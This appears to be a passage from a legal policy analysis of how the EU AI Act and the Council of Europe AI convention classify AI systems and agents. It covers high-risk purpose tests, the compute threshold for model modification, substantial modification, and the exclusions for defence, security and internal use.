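The test works well for a product with one purpose, but many systems built on language models have several. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. Adding search or email to a chat product may let it serve more purposes, but being classed as general-purpose does not by itself make it high-risk.

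Under the draft guidelines, the provider's description of such a system can do so. If a company presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Terms of service that forbid using the assistant for recruitment will not exclude that use if the company's advertisements show it choosing between job applicants.

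Capability thus has a small role in the system rules, since a provider cannot intend a use that its product makes impossible. If an assistant advertised for "any office task" can only answer questions from a product manual, hardly anyone would foresee its use to assess loan applications. That use becomes feasible once the provider connects the assistant to customers' bank records. The connection could then help to change the legal classification, even though the weights and the advertisement stay the same.

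The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the user, arguing that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides what the tool is for and so defines its intended purpose. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may then take on a provider's duties. This argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. The two are easier to reconcile when a provider has clearly ruled out a use and a customer goes ahead anyway. In that case, it makes sense for the customer to become responsible.

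The draft must also distinguish foreseeable use from foreseeable misuse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse does not in itself form part of the intended purpose. Whether a use counts as misuse may therefore depend on how clearly the provider excluded it. Companies have a reason to write careful restrictions, but these are much less useful if companies don't enforce them.

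### Linked systems

Companies could try to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a product into several harmless-looking systems. One agent might collect information about job applicants, another might summarise it, and a third might send the summary to a program that recommends whom to interview. Viewed separately, the first two could pass as preparatory tools.

The Commission's draft closes this gap by counting several systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Wilson Sonsini gives the example of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system. Arthur Cox adds that the same rule applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A component can stay outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separate and does purely procedural or preparatory work.

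This is the clearest case in the AI Act's system rules of integration changing the classification without any change to the models. Each of the three agents could be months old and fully documented, but joining them to the interview program creates a new high-risk system.

The draft is less clear about who is responsible for the result. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* concludes that responsibility extends across the full system. That is easy to apply if one company supplies all the parts, but if the three agents come from different firms and the employer connects them, the employer may be the only party that knows the combined system exists. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility between companies in such cases.

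The guidelines are not binding, and in late October 2026 the European Commission's help pages still described them as a draft. The dates when the duties apply have also changed. The July amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for products and safety components moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Why most agents are systems but few are clearly high-risk

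Almost every agent meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system because it works with some autonomy and infers which message to send or which file to change. But this ability is not one of the tests in Article 6 for whether a system is high-risk.

The software firm's agent can run code, change records and send messages. If the firm sells it for preparing sales reports, Annex III does not list that purpose, and the agent is unlikely to be a safety component. The firm could give it better tools, a longer memory and permission to work overnight without supervision, and it would still not be high-risk. If a customer bought the same agent to rank job applicants, the employment rules would apply, even if it had fewer tools and a person checked every result.

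The many agents that companies sell for general office work fall between these cases. Under the draft's strict approach to broad descriptions, quite a few of them might be high-risk, because general office work can include hiring staff and checking customers' credit. Their providers might then narrow the descriptions, or accept the high-risk duties so that they can sell to more customers. Until the Commission adopts final guidelines and regulators apply them, neither providers nor customers can be sure whether such an agent is high-risk.

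### What purpose and rights leave out

A law concerned with tools benefits from covering systems because the regulator can examine the product as people use it, including its filters, memory, data and permissions. Such a law can require the provider to justify an agent's permission to change files, which the regulator would have to predict if the law covered only the model.

The weakness of both instruments is that they don't grade systems by capability. Under the AI Act, the provider of a fairly simple program that scores loan applications has heavy duties, while the provider of an agent that can find and exploit faults in a company's network may have very few if it sells the agent for ordinary programming. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse when managing risks, but foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk.

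There is still a good case for classifying systems by purpose. A simple program that wrongly stops a welfare payment harms the recipient as much as a sophisticated one would. A capability threshold would miss most systems of this kind, because a system doesn't need to be very capable to make unfair decisions. For discrimination, privacy and unfair treatment, how a system is used is usually a better guide to the harm than its benchmark score.

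The argument is weaker for harms from misuse, because a system's stated purpose won't include uses such as hacking into hospitals. The AI Act leaves these dangers mainly to its model rules, so the model's developer does the testing, possibly without knowing anything about the tools an integrator will add later. The integrator knows about the tools, but the system rules may not require it to test what they make possible. Both sets of rules can therefore miss an agent that becomes dangerous through integration and has no listed purpose.

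The convention partly avoids this problem, because its scope depends on possible effects on rights as well as on the provider's description. A hacking agent could violate people's privacy however its provider advertised it. States would have to address that risk, but they could do so with an existing criminal law against hacking, which would punish the attacker without requiring the integrator to test anything.

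These rules are also hard to supervise because there are so many systems. A mail filter, a shop's chatbot and a program that recommends films may all be AI systems. No authority can examine every one, so providers assess their own products and regulators check some of the results. Providers also decide initially whether an Article 6(3) exception applies. A company may learn that it misjudged its product only after a complaint.

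The European Commission can revise the list of uses as technology changes, and must review it every year. It could, for example, add a kind of agent that makes decisions about employees. But Article 7 limits new entries to the eight existing areas. Adding a general category for agents with dangerous tools would require amending the Act itself.

### The test case under the system rules

At step (a), the chat page is an AI system under both instruments. The AI Act makes the software firm its provider and requires that users know they are dealing with a machine. Under the draft guidelines, the page could count as high-risk if the firm advertised it for every possible purpose. Under the convention, the firm has no direct duties, but its state must address any risk the page poses to people's rights.

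The document search at step (b) changes what the system can reveal. If the documents contain personal information, the state's measures under Article 16 should account for the new risk to privacy. The system's classification under the AI Act stays the same unless the firm intends the search for a listed use. Even then, a search that only finds and organises documents may qualify as preparatory work.

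At step (c), the system can change records and send messages by itself. This matters under the convention if those actions could affect people's rights, and the stronger safeguards apply if the effect is significant. The AI Act still classifies the system by its purpose, so an agent that helps decide who receives sickness benefit is high-risk, but one that updates a stock list is not. If the agent's output feeds another company's decision system, a regulator may have to classify both together.

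Step (d) produces a new system, with the contractor as its provider. Without the exclusions for defence, both definitions would cover it. Even then, the AI Act would not clearly treat it as high-risk. Annex III has no area for military operations, and Annex I would make the system high-risk only if EU product law required an outside body to assess the equipment, which is unlikely for equipment made solely for armed forces.

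The convention would apply most fully at this step, because a contractor working for the armed forces acts on behalf of a public authority. The state would have to apply the whole convention to the contractor's work and could not choose the lighter measures for private companies. Removing the defence exclusion would therefore make much more difference to the convention than to the AI Act, whose high-risk list would also need a military entry.

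## When a change creates a new covered object

A developer publishes a model once, but companies keep changing the systems they build around it. A modification trigger is a rule that determines when such a change creates a new covered object or makes somebody else responsible for it. Without one, even a wide definition soon becomes ineffective. Suppose a law covers AI systems with all their tools but requires an assessment only before the first sale. A firm could assess its chat page in March and connect it to customers' bank accounts in April without assessing the connection. But if every change counted, the firm would need a new assessment whenever it corrected a spelling mistake in a prompt.

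### One third of the original training compute

Recital 97 of the AI Act accepts that companies can turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not say how large the modification must be. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicator. If C is the training compute of the original model and C′ is the compute that the company uses to modify it, the company counts as a provider when

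C′ > C/3.

The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. A company that trains all N weights of a model on D′ new tokens uses about 6ND′ operations, and the original training on D tokens took about 6ND, so

C′/C ≈ 6ND′/6ND = D′/D.

The size of the model cancels out, so a company in effect crosses the threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the developer used.

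For example, training a model with 250 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the trigger is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations trains it on about 6.7 billion tokens, roughly the text of 50,000 books, and uses only a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the trigger.

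The company can work out its own figure from its hardware. The guidelines multiply the number of chips (n), the time they run in seconds (t), their peak speed (h) and the average share of that speed they reach (u):

C′ = n × t × h × u.

An H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 64 of these chips would take less than four days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At the same speed, 10,000 of them would take more than three weeks to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the difference would be visible in a cloud company's bill.

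Connecting a tool uses no training compute, so C′ is zero at all four steps of the test case. That is below a third of any model's training compute, so no combination of documents, software tools and drones can trigger the rule. The guidelines also treat integration as separate from modification, since they describe companies modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system". If the defence contractor also trained a small adapter with 10<sup>20</sup> operations, it would change the model but use only a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to trigger the rule in this example.

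### When nobody knows the original figure

A model's developer may not have published C. If a company that wants to modify the model can't be expected to know C and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold for the model's legal category. That is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model.

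| Original model | Its training compute | Trigger if the company knows this | Trigger if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary general-purpose model | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Systemic-risk model above the compute threshold | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Systemic-risk model that the Commission designated below the threshold | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

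The fallback usually makes the rule stricter, so a modifier has a reason to find out the real figure. But it makes the rule looser for a designated model that took little compute to train. In the last row, a company that cannot find out the figure may do about twice as much training before becoming a provider as a company that knows it.

### What the rule leaves with the original provider

A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties under Article 55.

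Few companies are likely to be in this position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional, and the guidelines call the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the threshold never applies to the original provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be hard to tell who made the change, because the developer still holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

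The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. But that doesn't mean the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The extra training that taught Toolformer to use tools, and so to beat a much larger model, took less than 1/300 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. If another company had done this training, the original developer would have remained the only provider under the guidelines' indicative threshold. It would have had to predict the change, just as it has to predict which tools integrators will connect.

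Companies could also stay below the threshold in several ways. The guidelines do not say how to count a series of modifications by different companies, so two related firms could each train the model with a quarter of the original compute and argue that their own modification was too small. For a model without systemic risk, the rule counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. A company could therefore spend heavily on generating excellent training examples with another model, then train briefly on the results. These methods still require a lot of money and skill, so they matter less than adding tools without changing the weights, which is much cheaper.

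### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act's rules on systems use a different trigger, which Article 3(23) calls a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

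Adding a tool can count as a substantial modification under this definition. Suppose an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants from their CVs, and connects it to a service that searches the applicants' social media pages. The weights and the purpose stay the same. But the new information could make the rankings less accurate or introduce a bias that the provider never tested for, so the system might no longer comply. If the provider had planned for this connection and assessed the agent with it, the employer could switch it on without making a substantial modification.

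Article 25(1) determines who is responsible afterwards. A customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, or if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. The same applies if it makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if its current user intends to keep it.

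A change of purpose can create a new covered object without any technical change. A company that buys an agent for sales reports and sets it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent has the same tools as before. Article 25 may also apply to the employer who joins three separate agents to a program that recommends whom to interview. The employer has probably become the provider of the combined system by giving the agents a joint purpose that is on the high-risk list.

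But if the software firm in the test case gives its sales agent the power to run code and change records, neither part of Article 25 applies. The agent was never high-risk, so it had no conformity assessment to reopen, and its purpose is still to prepare sales reports. Adding tools can therefore activate the trigger for systems, but only after the system's purpose or its role in a product has made it high-risk.

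Whether a change is substantial depends heavily on documents that the provider writes. A provider could protect itself by listing every tool that customers might connect. Doing this honestly would be hard, because the provider would have to show that the system still complied when each tool was connected, and probably when tools were combined. Article 43(4) gives similar protection to high-risk systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

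Providers of older systems have a further reason to keep changes small, or to describe them as small. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that sells a recruitment agent before December 2027 may therefore prefer to describe adding a new tool as a minor update.

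When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* appeared in June 2026, there was little official guidance on any of this, and the AI Office was still working on its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Systems that change while people use them

Article 25 is written as if a particular person makes each change. But an agent may change its own behaviour by finding a new way to use its existing tools, or by saving notes that alter how it handles later cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the border between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

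Gardhouse and colleagues see a more general problem. They think the Act tacitly relies on a system having clear limits at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that both assumptions are fragile for agents. If nobody can tell when a change happened, a rule that reopens an assessment after a change is of little use.

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start by keeping a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They offer this as a way to comply with several EU laws at once, but it would also make modifications easier to detect. An auditor could compare this month's inventory with the one in the original assessment, and a new connection to a payroll database would appear as a new line. Changes in how the agent used an existing connection would be harder to find, and the auditor would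 need records of what the agent had done.

### The duty to help a new provider

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 has to assess a system that another company built. Its engineers may not know how the initial provider tested the system or where the system tends to fail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments to the AI Act, sets out in more detail what the initial provider must do to help.

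Under the amended Article 25(2), the initial provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and how it can fail, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The employer with the social media search, for example, might get access to a test version of the agent and a list of cases in which it had ranked people badly.

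These duties do not apply if the initial provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a firm that sells a tool for sales reports and forbids its use in recruitment, because the firm should not have to assign engineers to help a customer who ignored the restriction. But it also removes the help when the new provider is likely to understand the system least, and job applicants bear some of the consequences. A single sentence in the terms of sale may be enough to avoid the duties, so many providers of general office agents will probably include one.

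The exception is also awkwardly worded, because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the initial provider's responsibility. On a literal reading, a firm that had forbidden high-risk changes might therefore remain a provider of the changed system. The legislators probably did not intend this, since the exception goes on to mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation.

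Under Article 25(4), which expressly mentions tools, a company that supplies an AI model, a tool or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The developer of the social media search would come under this rule. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, though developers of general-purpose models are not. The rule ensures that the provider can learn about a tool, but it creates no duty when the tool is used in a system that is not high-risk.

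### Renewed testing under the convention

Article 16(2)(g) of the Council of Europe convention calls for new tests, where appropriate, when a system is "significantly modified". The convention doesn't define the phrase or tie it to training compute, a conformity assessment or a list of purposes. A state could decide that giving an agent access to police records is a significant modification, even if the agent's weights and stated purpose stay the same.

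This trigger renews a duty, but the state remains responsible throughout for having suitable measures. The state also chooses who does the testing, probably the company or public body that made the change, which knows what it connected. The words "where appropriate" and "significantly" leave plenty of room to avoid the duty. A company could describe a new connection as maintenance, and a government could read the words narrowly. A new tool can trigger the convention's duty again, but two states could treat the same tool differently and both claim to comply.

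### Measuring behaviour or classifying the change

Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) go beyond training compute and propose a trigger that depends on measured changes in behaviour. In a simple version, an evaluator would give the original and modified models the same tasks and count the modified one as new if the results differed by more than a set amount. This would correct a weakness of the one-third rule, because a modification would count if its effects were large enough, however much compute it took.

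Whether a new tool would create a new covered object depends on what the evaluator compares. If the evaluator compares only the models, without tools, identical weights will produce the same results apart from chance. To detect the tool's effect, the test would have to compare whole systems on tasks that require it. Questions about history, for example, would show no difference between a chat page and an agent that can operate drones.

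Chance variation is a problem in either case, as Liu and Han's reruns of unchanged agents showed. An evaluator would need many runs to tell a real change from ordinary variation, and a small integrator might not be able to afford them. The evaluator would also need access to the original version, which is easy with open weights but may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn an older model from its servers. Companies could influence the result by choosing tasks that the modification barely affects, or by testing the system before they switch on its most powerful connections.

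Hacker and Holweg (2025) focus on the kind of intervention a company makes. This is easier for the company to classify, because it knows without running tests whether it has rewritten a prompt, trained an adapter or connected a database. Adding a new tool would trigger a rule based on the kind of intervention if the drafters had listed tool connections, but they would then need finer categories, since a calculator and an interface to drones are both tools. They would also have to update the list as engineers invented new methods.

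A list also gives companies ways to avoid duties. If training a model on customer records brought new duties but saving notes about the same records did not, companies would save notes instead. Sun and colleagues observe that it can already be unclear whether a modification belongs to the model or to the rest of the system. A company would naturally choose the answer with fewer duties.

The two approaches would work better together. A law could list connections that let a system do something new, such as making payments, changing official records or controlling equipment, and require new tests of the whole system only when somebody adds one. Most scaffolding changes would then need no new assessment, which fits the evidence that most make little difference. The integrator would do the testing, and the regulator could check the integrator's inventory of connections.

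This would cover the largest change in the test case, but the contractor or the armed forces that ordered the system would have to report it. Inspectors can examine a bomber to see whether an air force has converted it to another role, but a copy of an open-weight model looks the same whatever a contractor has connected it to.

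## Exclusions for defence, security, research and internal use

The contractor's drone system at step (d) meets the definition of an AI system in both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, but neither instrument covers it because both exclude defence. The exclusions for security, research and internal use are less clear-cut, and some depend on whether the drafters wrote "systems", "models" or both.

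| Provision | What it leaves out | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 3(2) | Protection of national security, if the state so chooses | Activities within the lifecycle of AI systems |
| Convention, Article 3(3) | Research on systems not yet available for use, under conditions | Research and development activities |
| Convention, Article 3(4) | National defence | "Matters" |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | AI systems |
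| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Scientific research and development as the sole purpose | AI systems or AI models |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release or first use | AI systems or AI models |

### What the convention leaves out

Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. The phrase comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps such matters out of the organisation's remit, so the drafters had little choice but to exclude them. "Matters" is broader than "systems" and could include training a model for an army as well as the army's use of the finished product. According to the explanatory report, other international law may still apply to military AI.

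Under Article 3(2), a state "is not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out, but it may choose to. One country could exempt its intelligence service while another applied the rules on risk assessment and remedies to its own service and let its national oversight body check the results, and both would comply. The convention doesn't cover military AI, so a government that wanted the same rules for its army would have to adopt them in national law.

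The national security exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. If the police use a face recognition system to find shoplifters and an intelligence service uses the same system to follow suspected spies, the state may exclude only the intelligence service's use. Ordinary police work stays in scope unless national security is at stake. Excluded activities must still respect the human rights treaties the state has joined. Where those treaties apply, any interference with rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

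The explanatory report has no similar passage about systems with both civilian and defence uses. A court would probably reason the same way, because selling a system to a hospital is hardly a matter of national defence, even if an army buys it too. The report is not binding on such points, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) treats it as an aid to interpreting the treaty rather than an authoritative reading.

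Article 3(3) exempts research and development if the system is not yet available for use and the testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that tested face recognition on passers-by would probably fail the second condition, even if it had never released the product. Exempt research must still follow human rights law and professional ethics. The explanatory report doesn't specify to whom a system must be available before the exemption ends, so a system used only by the developer's own staff is a borderline case.

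### Military and security use under the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who carries out the work. A private contractor can therefore benefit from it, and being a defence ministry is not enough to qualify.

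The word "exclusively" matters most for systems with more than one use. If a company offers a face recognition system to both intelligence agencies and the police, the system is in scope from the start, and the company must meet a provider's duties. A purely military system comes into scope if somebody later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever uses it this way must first check that it complies.

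A civilian system stays in scope when an army uses it for defence, although the army's use is excluded. The provider can therefore have duties for the system while the army has none for that use.

The guidelines also explain that the EU's Court of Justice takes national security to mean protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. A government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security.

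Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion contradicts the Court's earlier decisions and that a future ruling might narrow it. She also points out that national security is difficult to separate from public security. The Act covers police work against threats to public security, but the police and an intelligence agency could both investigate the same bomb threat. If they shared one system to analyse phone records, the Act would apply to only part of what the investigators might regard as a single task.

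### Why governments wanted the exclusions

The reasons for the military exclusion are partly legal. Recital 24 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases it on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which protects member states' responsibility for national security. It also refers to the special character of defence policy, which comes under public international law. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) finds this reasonable for autonomous weapons, because they need international rules and not just European ones.

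The Statute gave the convention's negotiators a reason to leave out defence, but it did not oblige them to leave out national security. Their individual motives are hard to establish. In 2025, Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for the states' positions and learned that they were not public. Campaigners had complained during the talks that the involvement of countries such as the United States was weakening the safeguards, a claim she considers difficult to document. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (March 2024) reported only that "some states" were pressing for a blanket exemption for security and defence.

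*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample. It left defence out of its own comparison, partly because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government with no published rules on military AI has any.

Critics accept that states need some secrecy, but object to the breadth of the exclusions. In a statement reported by ECNL, a civil liberties group, the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. States may restrict certain rights on that ground, but only by law and only as far as necessary. *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the opinion of the Council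 of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly on the draft treaty, proposed a similar condition, which would have let states exclude security and defence activities only if those activities complied with international human rights law.

The older human rights treaties still apply to AI surveillance and military AI, but the exclusions remove protection in advance. Article 16 of the convention would otherwise require a state to ensure that an intelligence agency's system is assessed before and during its use. Without that duty, a person whom the system wrongly identifies as a terrorist may have to go to court afterwards, if they find out that a system was involved.

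### Whether the model's developer keeps its duties

Article 2(3), the military exclusion, excludes AI systems from the Act but doesn't mention AI models. Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which concern research, mention both. The drafters evidently excluded models when they meant to, and Recital 97 distinguishes models from systems. On a literal reading, the military exclusion therefore removes the contractor's drone system from the Act, but the duties for the model inside it still apply.

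This reading is hard to dispute as applied to the developer in the test case. The developer published its model for everyone long before the contractor downloaded it, so the model was never exclusively military. It would be strange if a company were released from its duties towards the rest of the EU because one customer had built a weapon.

A harder case is a general-purpose model that a defence ministry pays a company to train for the ministry's use alone. Under the literal reading, the company might have to publish a summary of the training data and let the Commission evaluate the model. But Article 2(3) also provides that the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, and that sentence is not limited to systems. A government could reasonably argue that giving the Commission access to its military model would affect those powers.

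Legal scholars do not appear to have argued either side of this question in print. The closest comment is in a software vendor's guide, Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, which notes that duties for general-purpose models "fall separately on the model provider". The comment concerns products with both civilian and military uses, so it does not address purely military systems, and a vendor's guide carries little legal weight.

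The remaining duties would do little about the drones. The developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents, but an army may keep the facts secret, and if the model's weights are open, the developer may not even know that the army has it.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse military uses by contract. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. That was the company's own decision, and the AI Act's model rules contain no general ban on military use.

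### Research and use inside the company

AI companies often use a new model themselves before they release it, and may never release it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls this internal deployment and examines whether the Act covers it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In early 2026, METR estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. Companies also use such models to help develop later ones, so a fault in an unreleased model could affect later products.

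The argument that the Act applies is strong for systems. The Act covers providers that put a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a public authority that builds its own program to predict benefit fraud. Pistillo adds that the Act may apply even if the system runs abroad. For example, if a company in California runs a research agent on its own servers and sends the code the agent writes to colleagues in Paris, people in the EU are using the system's output.

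It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models used only internally. Article 2(1)(a) refers to placing general-purpose models on the market, but not to putting them into service, so on a narrow reading a model that never leaves the company is out of scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, interprets the Act as regulating only models on the EU market. The exception for research models and prototypes in Article 3(63) supports this view.

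Pistillo finds a broader reading more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, so most internal use would meet this condition. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But according to the European Commission's published answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

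The weakness of the broader reading is that it relies on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot override an article. A company could argue that Article 2(1)(a) requires a market and that its own research department is not a market.

Pistillo objects that the narrow reading would cover a less capable internal system while excluding one that might pose a systemic risk. Suppose a company has two systems that only its staff use. One is a small program trained to predict when computers in a data centre will fail. The other is a research agent built on the company's best unreleased model. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover the failure predictor but not the agent.

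This result holds only if a system falls out of scope along with its model. The text does not require that, since the company has still put the agent into service as a system for its own use. But keeping the agent in scope as a system would make little practical difference, because developing new AI models is not a listed high-risk purpose. The company would have few duties for the agent and none for the model inside it.

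The research exclusions also do not settle whether an agreement covers the trained model or the deployed system. Article 2(8) exempts work on a system or model before anyone puts it into service, such as choosing an architecture, training and laboratory tests. It does not exempt tests in real conditions, and the Commission gives the example of a town that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival.

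Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has specifically developed, and uses, only for scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research. To distinguish the two, Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, under which scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research, while using a large model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

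The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a discovery made purely out of curiosity may shape the next commercial model. The words "AI systems or AI models" create another difficulty. If a company put an ordinary general-purpose model into a system designed only for scientific experiments, the system would meet the test in Article 2(6) but the model would not. It is unclear whether the company would still have duties for the model.

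Legislators can avoid these problems by explicitly covering internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, whether or not the models are released.

### Step (d), and a civilian product that an army buys

Article 3(4) of the convention entirely excludes the contractor's drone system because it is a matter of national defence. The state could not choose to include it, although it could if an intelligence agency had commissioned the system to watch suspected terrorists. The developer's earlier work on the model was not a defence matter, so the state must still address any risks that work poses to people's rights. That duty does not extend to what the contractor later connected to the model.

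Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes the contractor's system because it is for armed forces only. The developer keeps whatever duties it already had for the model. If the contractor also offered the system to mountain rescue teams, the system would no longer be exclusively military, and the contractor would have to comply as its provider, even if the model and the drones stayed the same.

Suppose an army buys the software firm's agent from step (c), which the firm sells to ordinary offices, and uses it to plan ammunition deliveries. The firm remains the provider of a civilian system under the AI Act, but the army's use is outside the Act. This would be true even if the army's engineers connected the agent to drones, because the exclusion applies to military use "with or without modification". The rule that makes a company responsible for substantially changing a high-risk system would not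 apply to them. If the firm made a separate version only for armed forces, that version would be outside the Act from the start, even if it was almost identical to the civilian one.

The army's other uses of the agent might not be exempt. Modulos classes recruitment software in defence ministries as high-risk when it is used for civilian purposes, so if the army used the agent to rank applicants for ordinary office jobs, it would probably have a deployer's duties. Under the convention, planning the ammunition deliveries is a defence matter, but the firm's design and sale of the agent remain civilian activities that the state must address.

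A military system can also move into civilian use. If the contractor's customer lent its drones to a fire brigade during a forest fire, the AI Act would apply to the brigade's use, and the brigade would have to check that the system complied. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the models. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied to the wider criticism that military AI already has to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Those standards were not written to protect the people whom a civilian authority films from the air, though they might well make the drones reliable. Besliu also found that no single EU institution has the authority to track AI systems after projects financed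 by the European Defence Fund end, so a regulator might not learn that such a system had passed to a new user.

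## How weapons treaties and export controls define their objects

The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention leave military AI to other international law, including arms control. Negotiators of weapons treaties have often dealt with objects that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies have used it as a poison gas. An aircraft built to drop bombs can later carry fuel instead. Export control officials have a similar problem with goods that have both civilian and military uses.

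### Chemicals defined by their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its parties from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Many ordinary industrial chemicals fit that definition, so Article II adds a test of purpose. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

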